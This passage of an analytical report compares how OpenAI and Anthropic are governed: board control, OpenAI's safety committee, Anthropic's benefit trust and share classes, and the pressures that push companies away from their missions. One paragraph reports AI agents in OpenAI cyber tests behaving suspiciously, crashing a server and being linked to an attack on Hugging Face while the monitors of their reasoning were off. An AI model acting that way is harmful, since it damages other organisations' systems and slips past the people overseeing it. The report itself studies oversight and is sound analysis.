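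But the board could not stop employees from leaving. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, and on 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go there unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed their letter and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier, also signed. If the employees had left, the directors would have kept control of a laboratory with almost no staff, while its former employees built similar models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any say.

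On 22 November the board gave way and reinstated Altman. Every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

Many employees owned a share of the company's future profits, so they had a financial reason to save it. Some may have trusted Altman more than directors who had explained very little. The letter can't show which motive mattered more.

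Accounts also differ on what the directors were protecting. In their public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them and did not mention safety. Press reports described a fear that he was selling products too quickly and a quarrel over a research paper in which Toner criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The directors had also learned about ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may just have disliked Altman.

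A board can't judge whether a model is safe to release unless it can rely on what its chief executive tells it, even if nobody has yet hidden a particular danger. But the directors never made that case to the staff in enough detail to persuade them, and by the time the directors needed support, nearly everyone had sided with the chief executive.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. The nonprofit would own a significant stake but no longer control the company. Investors had pressed for change. According to The Fletcher School, a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business with no limit on returns. The Japanese investor SoftBank also made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

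Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that nonprofit control allowed OpenAI to use market forces without letting them overwhelm its charitable purpose, and that giving up this control would violate the directors' duty to the public.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object to the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice explains in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in this case means "all of humanity". A patient in a hospital that loses its computers therefore has a legal representative at OpenAI, which she would not have at an ordinary public benefit corporation, but she can't make that representative act.

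In May 2025, after talks with the offices of both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) promised that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. The two attorneys general agreed to the revised plan in October.

### Who controls OpenAI now

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that when the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of the business, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent, and other investors and current and former employees owned the remaining 47 per cent.

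The Foundation controls the company through a special class of share, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and lets it remove them at any time. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year with two-thirds of their votes, but the Foundation would choose the replacements. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 per cent stake and still control the board. Having no financial stake might make it more independent or just less interested.

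The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the Foundation's other powers and what directors may consider when they use their own powers.

| Decision | Who decides | What they may consider |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business, such as prices | The company's board | The mission, shareholders' returns and the people affected |
| Safety and security | The company's board, with the approval of the Foundation's safety committee | The mission only |
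| Who sits on the company's board | The Foundation | The mission |
| Selling the company, changing its mission or creating new shares that elect directors | The company's board, with the Foundation's written approval | For the Foundation, the mission |

The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. This notice gives the state time to go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give the state an automatic veto. The memorandum also leaves the Foundation's board free to give up the Class N shares.

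The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission every year, which is more than Delaware's statute requires.

### Decisions that must ignore profit

Suppose OpenAI owned the flawed model and could release it on Monday. Its certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so they could not weigh $100 million in lost profit for shareholders against the danger to hospitals, as the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could.

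They could still decide to release it. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and they might believe the model would help more patients than it harmed. They might also argue that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals and so influence how AGI turns out. That argument would let them consider money again, as a means to the mission, and the rule doesn't clearly exclude it.

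Much also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, which OpenAI has not publicly defined. A cyberattack surely counts. A companion chatbot that makes one user in a thousand depressed is a less clear case, although the memorandum separately commits OpenAI to reducing risks to teenagers and others. The prices poor countries pay and a product's effect on jobs probably fall outside the rule. On those matters the directors balance the mission against profit, whereas in the 2019 company the mission came first in everything. Not For Private Gain had objected to the loss of that priority before the restructuring, and the attorneys general restored it only for safety and security.

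The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions and stop a release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend the company's board meetings and see its papers. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions had held up other releases. He said nobody had resisted, so the committee has not had to overrule managers who were determined to go ahead. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delays were or what they cost.

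The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised harder questions about what the committee knows. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test on 27 June but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. The systems that normally monitor models' reasoning weren't running on the tests involved. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack.

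The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the company. The campaign is not neutral, but it judged that OpenAI had complied, or probably complied, with most of the terms it examined. Its point about staff is strong, because a committee can't stop a test it doesn't know about.

### Nine people on both boards

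Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance, and it does mean most of the Foundation's directors hear what the company's board hears. But if the company's board made a reckless decision, most of the people who could dismiss its directors would be judging a board they sit on.

The agreements required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreements' first year, concludes that the appointment met the minimum requirement but not its intent. Two other directors who joined in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both the Foundation's board and the corporation's,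 and run companies that are OpenAI customers.

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. This overlooks the board's failed attempt to do so in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive. Kolter's two delays are better evidence against Weissman's claim, though they were much smaller decisions than the dismissal.

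### What the nonprofit received for the cap

In the restructuring, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profit above the investors' cap in exchange for a 26 per cent stake. If investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and had received every dollar of profit until they reached that cap, the nonprofit's old claim would have entitled it to everything after the first $1 trillion.

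| Total profit paid to owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these invented figures, the nonprofit does better with the stake if total profits are below about $1.35 trillion and with the cap if they are higher. The cap's advantage would be large if AGI proves as lucrative as OpenAI's founders imagined. Lower caps for later investors would reduce the $1.35 trillion threshold.

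The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At the time, 26 per cent of the company was worth about $130 billion, so the whole was worth about $500 billion. If OpenAI issued no new shares, the warrant would therefore pay out only if the company became worth more than $5 trillion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company.

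At the end of 2025, the Foundation held OpenAI equity and share rights worth about $167 billion, and it made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Because its wealth now rises with OpenAI's share price, its directors have a charitable reason to want higher profits, but they also have a duty to ignore profits when safety is at stake.

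### The missing word

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine annual tax filings and removed the last reference to safety in the 2025 form. An earlier version described AGI that "is safe and benefits all of humanity". Critics saw the removal as a sign of the company's priorities.

The nonprofit's legal purpose is in a different document, its certificate of incorporation, and the attorneys general required that purpose to stay the same. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that losing the word was "not that consequential", because the Foundation must still focus on safety and can veto the company's decisions about it. He is probably right about the law. A catastrophe would not benefit humanity, so directors who consider only the mission still have to consider safety. But the old wording would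 have made it harder to defend a dangerous release by pointing to its benefits.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit, claiming the two men had broken an agreement the three made when they founded OpenAI. He dropped the case that June and filed a similar one in August, which went to trial in 2026. On 18 May a federal jury ruled against him.

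A plaintiff can lose such a case for reasons unrelated to whether the defendant kept its promises, so the verdict alone is weak evidence that OpenAI has stayed faithful to its mission. The verdict also didn't release OpenAI from its agreements with the attorneys general.

Witnesses at the trial described OpenAI's structure under oath. Kolter's account of the two delays comes from the trial, and former directors testified that Altman had misled them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's full role. Still, the description is strange, because the nonprofit has a committee that can stop any release.

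### Did OpenAI have to change?

OpenAI argues that it needed to restructure because building AGI takes far more money than donors will give, and investors want ordinary shares. Before the restructuring, OpenAI said the change would let the company raise the capital its mission required, and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the business. A nonprofit that fell behind for lack of money would have little influence over how anyone built AGI.

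That is a good argument for having investors, and Microsoft's billions support it. It is a weaker argument for removing the cap, since Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion with the cap in place. But OpenAI later needed much larger sums, and its new investors had made their terms clear. It is weakest as an argument for the original plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI kept that control, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June 2026 that the company was valued at $852 billion. Investors evidently tolerated the Foundation's powers, though they may have assumed that it would rarely use them.

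Critics therefore have a strong case that OpenAI asked for more freedom than it needed. They are also right that the final structure weakened the nonprofit in two ways. The mission has less priority outside safety, and the nonprofit would no longer be the main beneficiary if OpenAI became enormously successful. The written safety rules are at least as demanding as before, but it is uncertain whether nine directors with duties to both organisations will apply them when a delay would be expensive.

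### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a share offering in June 2026. The company said that it might take "a while", because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). The following month Altman ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work OpenAI still had to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

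Public investors would buy shares in a company whose directors they couldn't choose. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure stopped it from selling shares at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

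## Anthropic: a benefit trust inside a listed company

Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion for itself and some existing shareholders in its initial public offering (IPO), and sold another $26 billion of stock to seven technology companies at the same price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect the company's mission. Its trustees own no Anthropic shares but elect most of the company's directors. The founders control nearly everything else that shareholders vote on.

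### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

An early version of the trust appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021. In 2023, Anthropic explained the design as a response to externalities. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public can't. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status didn't solve this, because directors would still answer only to shareholders, so Anthropic created what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

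Anthropic intended the trust for rare decisions with enormous consequences, not daily business. One example was whether the company's leaders test future models carefully for catastrophic risks or put being first to market above everything else. A decision about a model that helps people shut down hospitals is probably close to that kind. Anthropic also called the trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend the design to others.

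### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of its prospectus, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
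| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board; no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the offering price, each stake is worth about $20 billion. Together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company but have a majority of the general vote.

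New share issues can't dilute the founders' Class F share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their jointly owned company. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, quotes the filing's justification for the founders' control, which is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be, but they also have billions at stake, and the trust was based on the different idea that people with no money at stake should help decide who runs the company.

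### How the trustees are chosen

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote and must notify a committee of the board in advance. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Neither the founders nor investors vote on who becomes a trustee.

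Four of the five places were filled at the time of the listing. The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, is the head of a think tank on defence and foreign policy, the Center for a New American Security. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

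None of the four trustees made their name in AI safety, although the prospectus lists it among the areas of expertise trustees are meant to have. Paul Christiano, who did, was one of the first trustees but now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If people disagreed about whether a test result was alarming, trustees without technical training would have to rely on someone else's judgment, quite possibly the company's.

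The trustees' legal duty is also weaker than the trust's name suggests. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its shareholders' financial interests with its public benefit purpose and the interests of the people it affects. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security matters.

### Seven directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The general shareholder vote fills three of them, and the founders' Class F share is enough to decide that vote. The trust fills the other four, but Zinner notes that one of these needs additional approval, which comes from a committee the founders will probably control. In practice, the founders choose three directors, the trust chooses three, and the seventh has to be acceptable to both.

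The trust had filled only three of its board seats by early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). It had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

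### The trust wants to wait and management doesn't

Suppose Anthropic owned the flawed model, and management wanted to release it on Monday while the trustees wanted three more months to fix it. The trustees couldn't order a delay themselves, because their Class T share lets them vote on directors but not on products. They would have to rely on the board to delay the release.

Assume that a simple majority of directors decides, and that the three directors chosen in the general vote support management.

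| What the trust's directors do | Votes to wait | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four support the trustees | 4 | 3 | The model waits |
| One of the four sides with management | 3 | 4 | The model goes on sale |
| The trust replaces that director with one who wants to wait | 4 | 3 | The model waits |
| The founders' committee blocks the replacement, leaving a vacancy | 3 | 3 | A tie |

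Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie. If that rule is still in force, Dario Amodei, who heads the management that wants to release the model, would break the tie in the last case. One of the trust's seats was vacant in October, so its directors could not have outvoted a united management even if they had all agreed.

The trust therefore has a majority only if all of its directors vote as the trustees want, including the one who needed the founders' approval. Those directors don't have to follow the trustees' wishes. Each has to balance the three interests in the PBC statute and might honestly conclude that the model's benefits justify the risk. The trust can remove directors who disagree, but it might not find and elect a replacement before Monday.

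If the trust had four votes, it could replace the chief executive as well as delay a model, because the board appoints the chief executive. OpenAI's directors used that power in 2023, but the staff forced them to reverse the decision. The threat alone of replacing directors or the chief executive may still work, since managers who know that four directors would support the trustees have a reason to compromise early.

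It is less clear whether the trust can block a decision directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block important decisions, under terms Anthropic hadn't disclosed. In its 2023 account, Anthropic mentioned only a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. A veto over mergers, for example, wouldn't necessarily let the trust stop a product launch.

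### Who can overrule the trust

In the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe", because an experimental structure might turn out badly. The required majority would grow as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. The company didn't say how large the majority had to be.

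Outside investors no longer seem to hold that power. loops found nothing in the company's charter, as of early October, that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required consent from the trust and from large majorities of other shareholders. Any remaining way to override the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

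After reading the first public version of the prospectus later that month, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if they had the employees' support. He didn't mention investors. The employees' Class E stock carries votes only on certain limited matters, presumably including overruling the trust. Anthropic amended the prospectus several times before the listing, but the description of the founders', employees' and trust's shares hardly changed.

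If Mowshowitz is right, the listing made the trust safer from Wall Street but more exposed to the managers it is supposed to check. A hedge fund can't buy enough shares to abolish the trust. But the founders are the managers in the dispute over the flawed model, and if the trust's directors voted to wait, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust.

The employees might refuse. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its attitude to safety, and a public fight would probably lead some of them to side with the trustees. But the value of their jobs and shares depends on the company's success. They may be able to get their way by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did.

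The founders' power to do this should end when enough of them leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The trust could therefore be weakest in the next few years, while the founders are still in charge, and Amodei expects AI to become dangerous in that same period.

### What investors agreed to

The cover of the prospectus says that Anthropic has "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" and that the company must balance investors' returns with other interests. It doesn't promise that the mission will always come first. The filing Lichtenberg quotes warns that Class A shareholders generally won't be able to change the result of any shareholder vote or director election, "regardless of how they vote".

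In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wants the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz took the company to mean that it would invite outside evaluators on its own, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. Eleven days after trading began, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for other companies, so the filing may have understated what it was prepared to do alone.

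The structure didn't visibly deter buyers. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic was a public benefit corporation. Two days before trading began, the company planned to sell 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each. The final offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, and the underwriting banks exercised an option to buy 147 million more.

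Strong demand doesn't prove that investors approve of putting the mission before profit. They may have expected the trust to do very little, or cared much more about Anthropic's growth. They are also used to having little say in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures, which show that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders who keep control usually do so to pursue their own business plans, and few of those companies had a trust that might ask them to give up profit.

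Shareholders who dislike a delay can still sell. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while burning through billions of dollars.

The offering gives Anthropic some room to be patient. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026. The new money could cover those commitments with about $46 billion left over. But commitments over a much longer period come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure.

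Some of the companies that receive this money are also shareholders. After the sale, Amazon owned about 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google about 13.4 per cent. Their Class N shares have no general vote, but suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

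### Pledges of stock and wealth

The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity. At the offering price, each would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The Class F share lets them do this without losing control of the company. The pledge should make the founders less tempted by profit, but each would still have about $4 billion tied to the share price.

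In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic separately committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The board may choose to add another 2 per cent of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the fund and earlier pledges together commit roughly 20 per cent of its shares to public benefit.

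The fund could make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic gives the example of workers whose lives AI disrupts. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity. Anthropic chose that form so that it could switch between kinds of giving. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive the money.

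These pledges could do a great deal of good, but they affect how the money is used after Anthropic has earned it and don't make a dangerous release less profitable. If releasing the flawed model on Monday raised Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, the fund would gain about $700 million. It could spend some of that on hospitals, but nothing obliges it to help the patients the model endangered.

### Who judges the public benefit

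Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* sets out five goals, which it calls pillars: to solve the technical problems of AI safety, to make safe practices universal with the support of law, to strengthen democracy and global stability, to expand prosperity, and to share AI's benefits with everyone. The company plans to report on them every year, which is more often than Delaware requires.

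The goals can conflict. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions that people defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws before attackers could exploit them. A model that helps defenders find flaws may also help attackers find them, so releasing it early could count as progress on prosperity but a failure on safety. The five goals don't specify how much of one the company should give up for another. Jensen objected to giving managers more than one aim for this reason.

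Anthropic is much better protected against a hostile buyer than Twitter was before Musk's takeover, which the law professor Stavros Gadinis mentioned to the Associated Press. Someone who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 per cent of the general vote and no say over the trust's four directors. The founders couldn't sell the company by themselves, because a merger needs the board's approval and the trust's directors could block it if they voted together.

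The structure does less to control how existing leaders use their discretion. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Roberto Tallarita discusses it as an experiment in corporate governance. One way to judge the experiment is by his and Bebchuk's point about leaders' incentives. The trust changes the incentives of four directors, who depend on it for their seats, but the other three depend on the founders, and the trustees depend only on one another.

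### No known refusal

The trust isn't known to have opposed Anthropic's management on anything. Its known actions are appointing board members and trustees, and Anthropic's leaders have publicly welcomed several of those appointments.

The empty record doesn't prove the trust has been passive. Trustees may have changed decisions through private conversations, and Anthropic may not have tried to release anything they objected to. Without the testimony in Musk's lawsuit, the record of OpenAI's safety committee might look just as empty.

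The trust contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's annual report on its public benefit. The commentary would be a natural place for trustees to record a disagreement, but the company itself publishes the report.

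## Whether public-benefit structures hold under financial pressure

As far as outsiders know, neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's trust has had to stop a release that managers were determined to make, so predictions of what would happen rest on theory, the experience of other companies, and how AI companies have treated their earlier promises. Some researchers expect staff and business partners to push a company towards profit, some worry more about overseers whom nobody can remove, and others think the legal structure makes little difference.

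### Shareholders who sell to the wrong buyer

Hart and Zingales call it "amoral drift" when market pressure makes companies give up their social commitments. In their account, the main pressure is the threat of a takeover, and even public-spirited shareholders may not resist one.

Suppose an AI company has a billion shares that trade at $100. A bidder offers $110 a share and plans to scrap the company's safety testing, which would cause $20 billion of harm to other people. Shareholders would gain only $10 billion in total, so those who cared about strangers as much as themselves would want the bid to fail. But one such shareholder with 1,000 shares would give up $10,000 by refusing to sell. If there is a one in 10 million chance that her shares decide the outcome, her refusal prevents only $2,000 of expected harm. She and the others therefore sell, and the bid succeeds. The threat of such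 a bid may lead directors to scrap the testing themselves first.

A shareholder vote on the company's policy avoids this problem, because her vote costs her money only if it decides the result.

OpenAI and Anthropic have largely protected themselves against a hostile takeover, since ordinary shareholders can't elect a majority of either board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that a greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", meaning indispensable employees and suppliers who own valuable shares.

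### Staff and suppliers with a stake

Employees who earn only a salary usually want a stable company, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails and most of the gains would go to others if it succeeds. Owning shares gives them a reason to favor risk. Start-ups often pay in shares because they have little cash, and skilled AI researchers are scarce enough to demand large stakes.

In February 2024 the investment firm Thrive Capital bought shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. But three months earlier, during the crisis over Altman's dismissal, outside investors had been pulling out of such deals and considering marking OpenAI's shares down to zero.

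Microsoft's power over OpenAI came mainly from its computers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or sue, but can't take away the company's staff or computers.

This explains the events at OpenAI well but is less reliable as a general prediction. The 1,386 frontier-company employees who asked the US government in 2026 to help control the pace of AI development presumably included many shareholders. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees asked the company to end its military contracts, but *Time* reported that they got no meaningful response. Employees who are hard to replace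 can force a company to change direction if enough of them agree, but owning shares is only one influence on what they want.

The chapter considers tying staff pay to safety, for example by giving employees extra shares after three years if the company has met its safety goals. It cites research which found that companies set social and environmental targets that executives nearly always meet, so it suggests that an outside body like Anthropic's trust should measure the results. Three years may also be too short for a danger to appear, but few recruits would accept pay that arrived much later.

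Another proposal is a low-interest loan that would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission. The new shares would penalise the other shareholders by diluting their stakes. A company that borrowed $10 billion at 2 per cent instead of 7 would save $500 million a year, which it could use to pay staff in cash. Finding enough lenders who care about the mission would be difficult, especially for companies that need tens of billions of dollars.

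### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter worry that guardians may be too powerful. With an ice-cream company as their main example, they argue that guardians who choose their own successors, and whom investors can't remove, may both hurt investors and defeat their own mission.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They wanted to serve both profits and people, an aim they called the "double dip". By 1999 the company's shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it for $326 million. Under the deal, Unilever gave nine of the 11 seats on a special board to independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the board had primary responsibility for protecting the brand and the company's social mission. The board had 11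 listed priorities, including opposing the use of a growth hormone in dairy cows.

The two sides kept their disputes private for about 20 years. The board says its objection in 2008 saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, from closure.

On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories when its Israeli licensee's contract ended in late 2022. Israeli law didn't allow the licensee to sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories. The chief executive added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board publicly objected that it had not agreed to this.

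| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a few days |
| October 2021 | New York State's pension fund said it was selling $111 million of Unilever shares; at least five other states also ordered sales |
| June 2022 | Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names |
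| July 2022 | The board sued Unilever |
| December 2022 | Unilever settled, and agreed to pay $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy Palestinian almonds |
| November 2024 | The board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and social media posts |
| June 2025 | Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year |
| December 2025 | Unilever finished moving its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which set a nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors |
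| January 2026 | The remaining independent directors had resigned after refusing to sign Magnum's code of conduct |

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed Unilever's investors and also made permanent the sales they had wanted to end.

### How much an ice-cream brand proves

The harm to investors is hard to measure, and nobody can say how much of the $10 billion fall the dispute caused. Unilever reported disappointing results in the same week as the boycott announcement, and a news report at the time attributed the fall in its shares to rising commodity prices. New York's $111 million was less than 0.1 per cent of a company worth about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but he had also failed in a bid for part of the drug company GSK. The settlement payments were much smaller than the $10 billion fall. They came to $5 million for charities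 and, after a later amendment, $2 million a year for at least ten years for almonds or the farmers who grew them. Unilever also paid legal fees and lost management time and goodwill. Fried has disclosed that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to a dispute that the article covers.

The directors failed to get what they wanted, although Unilever didn't give the licensee the English version of the brand. But they may have failed because they had too little power. They could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the business and its chief executive, and could give away the rights that made a boycott possible. A board that controlled the company might have carried out its decision, whatever it cost investors.

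Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only three companies Fried and Reiter know of that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. At the first two, investors could not remove the guardians, and both companies had a public crisis. Even if only a third of such structures led to a crisis, there would be a one-in-nine chance that the first two both did. OpenAI's investors also came out of its crisis richer, since Thrive bought shares at the $80 billion valuation only three months later. Harm to OpenAI's mission is more plausible than harm to its investors, because Sutskever and Murati, who reportedly cared most about safety, later left to start rival companies.

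Guardians look better in a wider sample of companies. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research that found foundation-owned companies are relatively profitable. Fried and Reiter exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk because what serves those companies' missions usually serves their investors too. That exclusion is reasonable, but it limits their sample to the companies where trouble was most likely.

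Fried and Reiter suggested that Anthropic may have avoided a similar crisis because a large majority of investors could dismiss its trustees. They also predicted that few companies would deliberately choose guardians whom investors couldn't remove. Anthropic's outside investors seem to have lost that power since the listing, but they still bought its shares for more than the company first asked. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because they may have expected the trust to do little.

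### Google DeepMind and two companies with guardians

Lévesque concludes that companies all end up following the market, whatever their structure. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because only its parent company's ordinary management can put its mission first.

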